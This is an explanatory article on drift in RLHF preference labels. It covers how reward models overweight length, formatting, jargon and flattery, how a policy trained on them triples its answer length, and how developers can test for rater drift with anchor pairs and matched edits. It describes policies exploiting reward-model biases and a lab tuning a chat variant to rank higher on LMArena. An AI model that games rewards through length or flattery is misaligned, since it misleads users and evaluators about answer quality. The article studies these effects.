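Suppose raters always give substance a weight of 1.0 and length a weight of 0.3. The reward model measures the length gap between two answers exactly, but its estimate of the substance gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two gaps are unrelated, a linear approximation gives:

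learned weight on substance = 1.0 × V / (V + 0.3²)

Here V is the variance of the true substance gaps in the labelled pairs, and 0.3² (0.09) is the variance of the error.

| Standard deviation of true substance gaps | Learned weight on substance | Learned weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Substance starts out counting three times as much as length and ends up counting about the same, although the raters' priorities stay fixed.

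Giving substance less weight improves the reward model's predictions for the close pairs it is trained on. When true gaps in substance are usually around 1, an apparent lead of 0.5 is mostly real. But when they are usually around 0.2, the same lead is mostly measurement error, and the best estimate of the true lead is only 0.15.

Using the same weights on pairs with wider gaps causes problems. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 in substance and answer B is longer by one unit. The rater prefers A, by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. On average, a reward model with the top row's weights also scores A higher, by 0.16, but one with the bottom row's weights scores B higher, by 0.15. A policy trained against the bottom-row model would gain about as much reward from a unit of length as from a unit of substance, and length is usually much easier to add.

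This result depends on the error staying the same size. If a better reward model reduced the error from 0.3 to 0.06 while the gaps shrank from 1 to 0.2, the weight on substance would stay at 0.92. A neural network can also learn a more flexible rule than a single weight, such as one that counts only large apparent leads, but it needs some pairs with large leads to learn it.

### Reward models and style

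A reward model can also exaggerate a preference without any measurement error. In the later round of the fluency and length example, raters chose the longer answer 66% of the time. Always picking the answer that a perfect reward model scores higher would select the longer one 81% of the time, because the scores leave out the noise in raters' choices. A policy that maximises the score turns a mild preference into consistent behaviour in the same way.

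In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and those with more formatting. The models' predictions followed both features more closely than the votes did, but even a perfect model would show some of that difference.

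Two other findings suggest that the models relied on style partly because they judged substance poorly. Early in training, a model predicted the preferred answer correctly 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter. With more training, accuracy rose when the shorter answer was preferred and stayed about the same when the longer one was. Predictions also tended to depend less on style with more data and larger models. This fits the formula, since a better model should measure substance with less error, but the study didn't measure that error directly. The labels also differ from ordinary pairwise labels because forum voters rate answers individually.

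Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

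Leaving out noise can't explain all of this. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people in more than half of the pairs. A model that always picked the answer people were more likely to prefer should disagree less often.

The models came much closer to people on list formatting, disagreeing with them about 15% of the time. They chose flattering answers about as often as people did overall, but often in different pairs, so they disagreed with people about 41% of the time. LLM judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

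Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for list formatting. The small lead for jargon might exist only because those answers were often better in other ways, but a reward model could still learn to reward the jargon itself.

However, the people who judged the edited answers were not the ones who had labelled the training data, which combines several datasets and includes some labels from LLMs. Part of the gap could therefore reflect a difference in taste between the two groups of judges, rather than a bias added by the reward models.

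Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the original winner. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, because the training pushed the models too far the other way. A developer who penalises every stylistic feature can therefore remove preferences that the model shares with people.

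### From a slight preference to answers three times as long

The policy can exaggerate a preference far more than the reward model does. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) collected about 40,000 labelled pairs and trained one reward model on the English and coding labels and another on labels in 13 other languages. It then used each reward model to train the same starting policy, Llama 3.3 70B.

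| | English and coding labels | Multilingual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length of preferred answers over rejected ones | 9% to 19% | 4% |
| Reward model prefers a correct short answer to a wrong short one | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Reward model prefers a correct short answer to a wrong long one | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Change in the length of the policy's answers after training | +238% to +279% | −5% to 0% |

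The two reward models were equally good at spotting a wrong answer when both answers were short. But when the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points and the multilingual model's by only 6. Training a policy with the English model raised its average answer length on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, from 3,020 characters to 10,203, while training with the multilingual model left the length almost unchanged.

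Preferred answers in the English and coding labels averaged between 1,785 and 2,285 characters, depending on the task type. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy's answers became far longer than those the reward model had learned from. The averages support this for typical answers, but they don't show that the policy exceeded the longest answer in the data. The policy's Arena Hard answers were also already longer than the typical labelled answer before training.

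The two sets of labels came from different annotators and covered different prompts, so length may not be the only reason for the contrast. Formatting was less predictable. Preferred multilingual answers had 77% more bold passages than rejected ones, yet the policy trained on those labels used no more bold than before. Counting which features are more common in preferred answers therefore doesn't reliably predict which ones the policy will exaggerate.

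The long answers were not clearly worse, either. After training with the English reward model, the policy's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0, although an LLM judge assigns that score and may itself favour length. When the prompt was to write a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the policy's answer also included an explanation of the notation, software recommendations and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a beginner might welcome these additions and that other users could skip them.

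New labels can limit this kind of growth. The policy trained against a fixed reward model, so raters had no chance to reject the longer answers during training. If raters had judged those answers in another labelling round, their labels could have trained the reward model not to give higher scores for length that doesn't help. The same loop of labelling and training that spreads drift can also correct a policy that has gone too far, if raters notice the problem.

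### The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version that people could download.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and LMArena changed its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the model was a chat-optimised version and that Meta was trying out many variants. The same article notes that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that the model's full name included "Experimental".

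LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. Its answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version did worse in LMArena's testing than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

The case shows how differently two versions of a model can perform with the same voters, but it isn't evidence that the voters' tastes had changed. Neither company's statement explains how Meta tuned the experimental version, so it's unclear how much of its success came from style.

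Choosing among variants can raise a score too. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site in one month before the launch. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will typically be about 20 points too high. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring variant will also favour whatever traits the voters reward, even without training on any votes.

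In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on the votes and prompts helps a model on similar prompts, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from better content or better presentation. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena leaderboard.

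### How rivals affect an answer's score

Besides style, the order of two answers in a fitted reward can reverse because the other answers in the data have changed, even though everyone's opinion of the two stays the same.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, or the date. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score, so it combines labels made in different contexts.

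They prove that the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, which comes from a voting rule of the same name. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers:

Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to B) over all answers B

The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. If the labels follow one set of Bradley–Terry scores, the Borda ranking matches the order of those scores, whichever other answers are in the set. When the labels depend on hidden context, adding or removing other answers can change the ranking.

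*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If a developer asks only about red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. If people also compare both colours with green, red gets seven votes in total (its Borda count), blue six and green two, and red now has the highest fitted reward.

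A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three pairs predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of these people prefer red to blue. Red's score is higher because everybody prefers red to green. Now suppose the colours stand for three kinds of answer, and a policy stops producing the green kind. In the next labelling round, raters compare only red and blue, so a reward model fitted to those labels scores blue above red, even though nobody has changed their ranking.

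Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions, since a neural network scores similar answers similarly and developers don't draw pairs evenly. But an answer's score still depends on the answers it is compared with. If both answers in each pair are independent samples from the policy, then by the same reasoning an answer's rank depends on its average chance of beating another sample from that policy. When the policy changes, the rivals that determine each score change too.

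A change in the raters can have a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of these users prefer answers about other topics to answers about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the reward model gives answers about the grant a lower score. A different mix of users could reverse that result. Developers do change their raters, as Meta did when it hired more annotators while training Llama 2.

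### When training makes a popular answer lose

Pairwise labels avoid a worse problem that appears when raters pick one favourite from a longer list. If the list has several answers of a popular kind, they split the votes of the raters who like that kind, and a reward model trained on those votes can score a less popular kind higher.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, derive when this happens if the policy writes every answer on the list and raters don't care which answer of their preferred kind they get. For two kinds of answer and lists of three, their condition simplifies to:

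the popular kind scores lower if p < (1 + z) / 3

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the popular kind of answer, and z is the share of the policy's answers that are the popular kind. When p is 60%, the reward model scores the popular kind higher until z reaches 80%, and scores the other kind higher beyond that. A policy that learns to give the answers most people want can therefore cause the next reward model to score those answers lower than the alternative.

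Xu and colleagues tested this using answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 gave more information. Another copy of GPT-4 simulated the raters and was told to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each list contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per list, its accuracy fell below 50%.

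The experiment used a single prompt and simulated raters, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### Disagreement is different from a context effect

In the colour example, each person's ranking stays fixed. Green changes the result only because the reward model merges labels from people who disagree. A decoy instead changes which of two options the same person chooses. Both effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a developer who sees only the merged labels could mistake one for the other.

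Rater disagreement and decoy effects need different remedies. If raters disagree, the developer can record who made each label and model groups of raters separately, or decide openly how to weigh the groups. These steps won't remove a decoy effect, because it occurs within each rater's own judgments. To address that, the developer would have to record which other answers the rater saw, or stop showing them.

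Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a maximal lottery, a rule that chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other mix of answers can beat it by majority vote. In the colour example it always picks blue, whether or not green is an option. But the lottery depends on people's pairwise choices, so it will change if a decoy or a change in the raters' priorities alters those choices.

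If a rater weighs attributes differently in June than in January, and the developer trains a reward model on both sets of labels, the model learns a mix of the conflicting priorities.

### All the labels or only the latest

A developer who has run several labelling rounds can fit the reward model to all the labels or only to the newest. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on labels from every round and trained the policy directly on the latest batches. The better choice depends on what has changed between rounds. The table assumes two rounds of equal size and takes its figures from two earlier examples, one on measurement error and one in which new attribute weights made a rater indifferent to a saved pair.

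| What changed between rounds | All labels | Latest labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift in the raters' standard | No effect | No effect |
| Mix change: substance gaps shrink from 1 to 0.2 | Learned weight on substance is 0.85 | Learned weight on substance is 0.31 |
| Weight change: chance of choosing A falls from 82% to 50% | Fitted chance is 66% | Fitted chance is 50% |

After the mix of pairs changes, the older pairs help because their gaps are wider, but this benefit shrinks as pairs with narrow gaps accumulate. When labels from the later round outnumber those from the first nine to one, the learned weight on substance falls to 0.60. Keeping old labels only slows this kind of drift unless the developer gives the older pairs extra weight or keeps adding new pairs with clear differences.

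Pooling old and new labels has the opposite drawback after a weight change. The fitted chance of 66% matches neither the rater's old priorities nor the new ones. The old labels delay an improvement if the rater has learned to check citations, but they limit the damage if the rater has become tired and started choosing by length. A model fitted only to the latest labels reflects either change immediately.

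Old labels also include comparisons with outputs the policy no longer produces. In the colour example, suppose the first round compares all three colours equally and the second compares only red and blue. A reward model fitted to both rounds still prefers red if more than three-quarters of the labels come from the first round. Otherwise it prefers blue, as most people do. The newest labels are more useful here because the policy no longer produces the third colour, which gave red its advantage.

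If every pair contains two answers from the same round, pooling labels across rounds gives the reward model no direct comparison between old and new answers. The model has to infer how they compare from features they share. A mistake there could make it score a whole generation of answers too high or too low, even though shifts in raters' judgments that affect both answers in a pair equally cancel out.

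One compromise is to keep all the labels but give the reward model the date of each one. The model could then use old labels for preferences that have stayed the same and learn separately about those that have changed. But answer quality also rises over time as the policy improves, so the model might still confuse a change in raters' preferences with a change in the answers they are comparing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to look for conflicts in the labels without specifying their cause in advance. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They trained it on a mix of labels from raters looking for helpful answers and raters looking for harmless ones, and it identified answers on which the two goals conflicted. The same method might flag answers that raters judged differently in different rounds, but it wouldn't show whether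 the raters had changed their minds or had disagreed from the start.

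## Tests that tell one kind of drift from another

A developer who suspects that raters have changed can ask them to judge saved pairs of answers, called anchor pairs, again in later rounds. The answers in these pairs stay the same, so a mix change can't alter the verdicts, and steady verdicts are no evidence against one. Mix changes, position bias and decoys need other tests.

| Possible change | Test | What stays the same | What can go undetected |
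|---|---|---|---|
| Any attribute weight | Relabel anchor pairs | Both answers | Mix changes, and weights on attributes that barely differ within the anchors |
| One attribute weight | Compare two edited versions of one answer | Everything except the edited attribute | Changes in other weights |
| Mix of pairs | Have current raters label old and new pairs | The raters | Which attribute is responsible |
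| Position bias | Show each pair in both orders | Both answers | Anything that doesn't depend on order |
| Decoy effects | Show a pair with and without a third answer | The pair | The influence of answers seen earlier |

### Relabelling saved pairs

The developer saves pairs from an early round, along with their prompts, layout and instructions, and hides them among the new pairs in a later round, reshuffling the sides. The developer then measures the change in how often raters pick, for example, the longer answer.

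Close pairs are the most sensitive to a change in weights. In the fluency and length example, suppose the weight on length rises from 0.30 to 0.39. If answer A leads by one unit of fluency and trails by one unit of length, its chance of winning falls from 92% to 89%. If it leads by 0.3 units of fluency and still trails by one unit of length, its chance falls from 50% to 43%.

The closest published example comes from IBM and uses short arguments written by people. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers decide which of two arguments most people would prefer. A few months later, the crowd judged a random 500 of the pairs again. The share of workers choosing a given argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds.

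That is good repeatability, but the design could have masked drift. A correlation can stay high even if every pair moves closer to an even split. The two arguments in each pair differed in length by at most 20%, so a change in how much workers weighted length would barely have shown. Toledo and colleagues also gave workers test questions based on earlier labels and discarded the judgments of anyone who failed at least 30% of those questions. Removing people who disagree with earlier verdicts makes a new wave of judgments look more like the old one.

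The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against annotator drift. Calibration tasks are risky if they teach raters to reproduce old answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data have no true label to check against, so an anchor test can show that raters have changed but not that they have got worse. No AI developer seems to have published results from relabelling the same pairs across training rounds, though some may do this relabelling privately.

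Many verdicts will flip even without drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about a third flipped after three days, so the developer needs to look at the direction of the flips. McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, applied the test to 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators. One annotator changed 19 labels, but only three changed to "annoying" and four from it, which looks like noise. The other annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches. Among this annotator's repeats, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, too few to confirm or rule out drift. These were labels on single items, but a small set of anchor pairs would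 also produce too few changes to judge drift.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A changed verdict on an anchor pair doesn't show which weight changed, because ordinary answers differ in many ways. Matched edits are two versions of the same answer that differ in one attribute, such as length, bolding or hedging. If the versions in the running example differ only by one unit of length, raters pick the longer one 73% of the time when the weight on length is 0.30 and 78% when it is 0.39. Repeating the test with the same edited pairs in each round tracks the weight on the edited attribute.

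It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original answer lists some benefits of exercise, and the lengthened version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A rater may prefer the longer version for the added information rather than the length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a partial solution for testing reward models. They have a language model rewrite an answer to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original, so that incidental changes appear in both and cancel out.

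In one test, researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change whether it began with a vowel, and also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite, which suggested that the reward model disliked opening vowels. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, but the reward stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

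Across several real reward models, this method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than simply comparing long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mostly an artefact of such simple comparisons.

The method assumes that the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Length may break the first assumption, since shortening an answer tends to remove details and lengthening it tends to add them. The method also works only for attributes that a rewrite can change.

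Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double rewriting to make the pairs that people judged in their study. They warn that people may notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two answers. Matched edits may therefore give a wrong estimate of how much an attribute matters in ordinary pairs. They can still show a change over time if that extra attention stays constant.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose which attributes to test by reading pairs of answers that a reward model has scored. They add each proposed attribute to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes only if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. The second condition gives some protection against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits, because its removals would tend not to lower the reward.

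Only 38% to 48% of the trained model's proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. The method is therefore better for finding candidate features than for establishing what a reward model rewards. A developer could run it on reward models from successive rounds, then use human raters to test the features whose effects had changed. The human test matters because the weight a reward model gives a feature can change even when the weight raters give it hasn't.

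### Varying the order and the options

Showing each pair in one order to some raters and in the reverse order to others measures position bias separately in each round. Pairs of identical answers work too, because any consistent preference between them must come from position. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two answers were, included identical pairs as an attention check. It also repeated other pairs after a delay with the order reversed. Either the passage of time or the reversed order could change a verdict on such a repeat, so a drift test should show half of its repeats in the original order.

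To test for decoy effects, a developer can randomly assign raters to one of three groups. The first group sees only answers A and B. The second also sees a third answer that A clearly beats but B doesn't, and the last group's third answer is one that B clearly beats but A doesn't. The developer then compares how often each group ranks A above B. The two groups with a third answer have the same amount to read, so a difference between them can't come from the effort of reading a third answer.

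Neither test shows whether the previous pair influenced a verdict. The developer can check this by randomising the queue and comparing verdicts on the same pair when it follows a pair of strong answers and when it follows a pair of weak ones.

### Splitting an observed change

In the running example, a mix change alone raises the longer answer's win rate from 58.3% to 66.2%. Suppose the developer observes 70%. If nothing else about the rater has changed, the weight on length must have risen from 0.30 to about 0.39. The mix change then accounts for 7.9 points of the increase and the weight change for 3.8.

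This calculation requires measurements of fluency, but the developer can split the change without them by using anchor pairs. Current raters label a random sample of first-round pairs as well as the new pairs. With a length weight of 0.39, they pick the longer answer in 60.7% of the old pairs and 70% of the new ones. The rise from 58.3% in the first round to 60.7% comes from the weight change, and the rest of the rise, to 70%, comes from the mix change.

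The weight change accounts for 3.8 points under the first method and 2.4 points under the second, and both figures are correct. Increasing the weight on length changes more verdicts when fluency gaps are small, so its contribution depends on which set of pairs the developer uses. Reports of such a split should state which set was used. The random sample must also represent the whole early round, so it can't consist only of the close pairs that make the most sensitive anchors.

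More careful raters could produce the same 70%. If the weights stayed at 1.0 and 0.3 but the noise in raters' choices fell from 0.5 to 0.36, the longer answer would also win 70% of the new pairs. The win rate of the more fluent answer helps separate the two explanations.

| | Longer answer wins | More fluent answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 58.3% | 83.2% |
| Later round, same rater | 66.2% | 60.5% |
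| Later round, more weight on length | 70.0% | 59.7% |
| Later round, less noise | 70.0% | 62.8% |

Anchors also distinguish extra weight on length from less noise. When A leads by one unit of fluency and trails by one unit of length, extra weight on length lowers A's chance of winning from 92% to 89%, while less noise raises it to 97%.

A developer can't correct new labels by subtracting the average change seen on the anchors, because a weight change affects each pair differently, depending on how the answers differ. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift in "both are bad" votes with a similar correction, but that drift was similar across models.

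### How many labels a test needs

For two independent waves of labels, the standard formula for the number needed in each wave is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the win rates in the two waves. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p1 to p2. Detecting a move from 58% to 62% takes about 2,350 labels per wave, while a move from 58% to 60% takes about 9,500.

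Better designs need fewer labels. With the matched edits described above, about 900 labels per wave are enough to detect the rise in the length weight from 0.30 to 0.39. If the same raters judge the same pairs twice and 32% of their verdicts flip, about 1,600 pairs are enough to detect a net shift of four percentage points.

The formula also assumes independent labels, but labels from one rater tend to resemble each other. If each rater supplies 47 labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.02, the developer needs 1 + 46 × 0.02 = 1.92 times as many labels, or about 4,500 from 96 raters instead of 2,350 from 50.

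### What else changes between rounds

Different raters can label the same pairs differently without anyone changing their mind. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the verdicts of specially trained in-house annotators with those of another group on 209 pairs. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie. A developer who changes raters between waves could mistake such differences for drift. If some raters take part in both waves, the developer can compare each one's later labels with their earlier ones.

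Even when the raters stay the same, they gain experience and receive new guidance. Touvron and colleagues report that Llama 2's annotators became more familiar with the work and faster at it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes giving annotators systematic feedback. Anchors would show the effect of that feedback but wouldn't separate it from spontaneous drift. To measure the effect of new instructions, the developer can randomly give half the raters the old instructions and the other half the new ones in the same week.

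Harder prompts change the mix of pairs even if the policy stays the same. Having each round's policy answer the same prompts separates the effect of better answers from the effect of harder prompts.

Raters who remember an anchor pair can also hide drift. Besides waiting longer before repeating the pair, the developer can give it to different raters from the same pool, but then it can't compare each person's earlier and later judgments.

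Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that drift can also occur because sustained stress or distressing material changes what raters prefer. If these conditions affect a whole team in the same way, its members will still agree, so agreement checks won't reveal the problem. The paper reports no test of this hypothesis on labelling data. Anchors could detect such a shift, but attributing it to stress would require records of workload, breaks and the material each rater had seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually lack these records, and sometimes rater IDs too.

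Consistent raters can still misunderstand the question. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". That person would pass every repeat test. Detecting such misunderstandings requires asking several questions about the same quality or interviewing raters.

Repeat tests are also a risky way to decide whose labels to keep. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators may have been more reliable, but they may also have held different views from those removed.

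### How well the remedies work

Style adjustment, which dates from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* in 2024, did not bring the Compar:IA ranking closer to capability benchmarks. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that controlling for length can remove useful information. An adjustment estimated in January will also be wrong in June if the weight on length has changed, and re-estimating it doesn't show whether the raters or the pairs changed.

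Later methods alter the reward model's training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with mixed results. For example, He and colleagues use the biases their method finds to write new training pairs, and report that the reward model exploits superficial features less and loses little general accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve one attribute of an answer while preserving the rest. All these methods require someone to decide which features shouldn't count. They can stop a reward model from exaggerating raters' preferences, but they don't stop raters from changing how much weight they give each feature.

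Analysing each answer separately before comparing the two has been tested only on LLM judges, and how much it helps depends on the judge. Jeong and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of a small Llama 3.1 model on adversarial pairs from 48.6% to 70.8%, but raised GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On ordinary pairs, it helped little or not at all.

The evidence on rubrics is mixed. Lawyers matched the intended order of quality less often with rubrics than with direct comparisons. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had an LLM score answers on about a dozen criteria, then learned the criteria's weights from people's choices. This predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, against 59.6% for an LLM judge that picked an answer directly. A rubric lists the criteria but doesn't set how much each one counts. Refitting the weights on the same anchor pairs in each round would test whether the weights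 had changed, though criteria that tend to occur together would still be hard to separate.

A tie option lets raters avoid inventing a preference. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, in most disagreements between the two groups, one group chose a tie and the other picked a winner. Forcing a choice would have turned some of those ties into arbitrary labels. Ties become more common as answers converge, so a developer who discards them trains on a shrinking and less typical share of the pairs. Raters may also change how large a difference they require before naming a winner, so the developer should include the tie option in the anchor tests and track how often raters use it.
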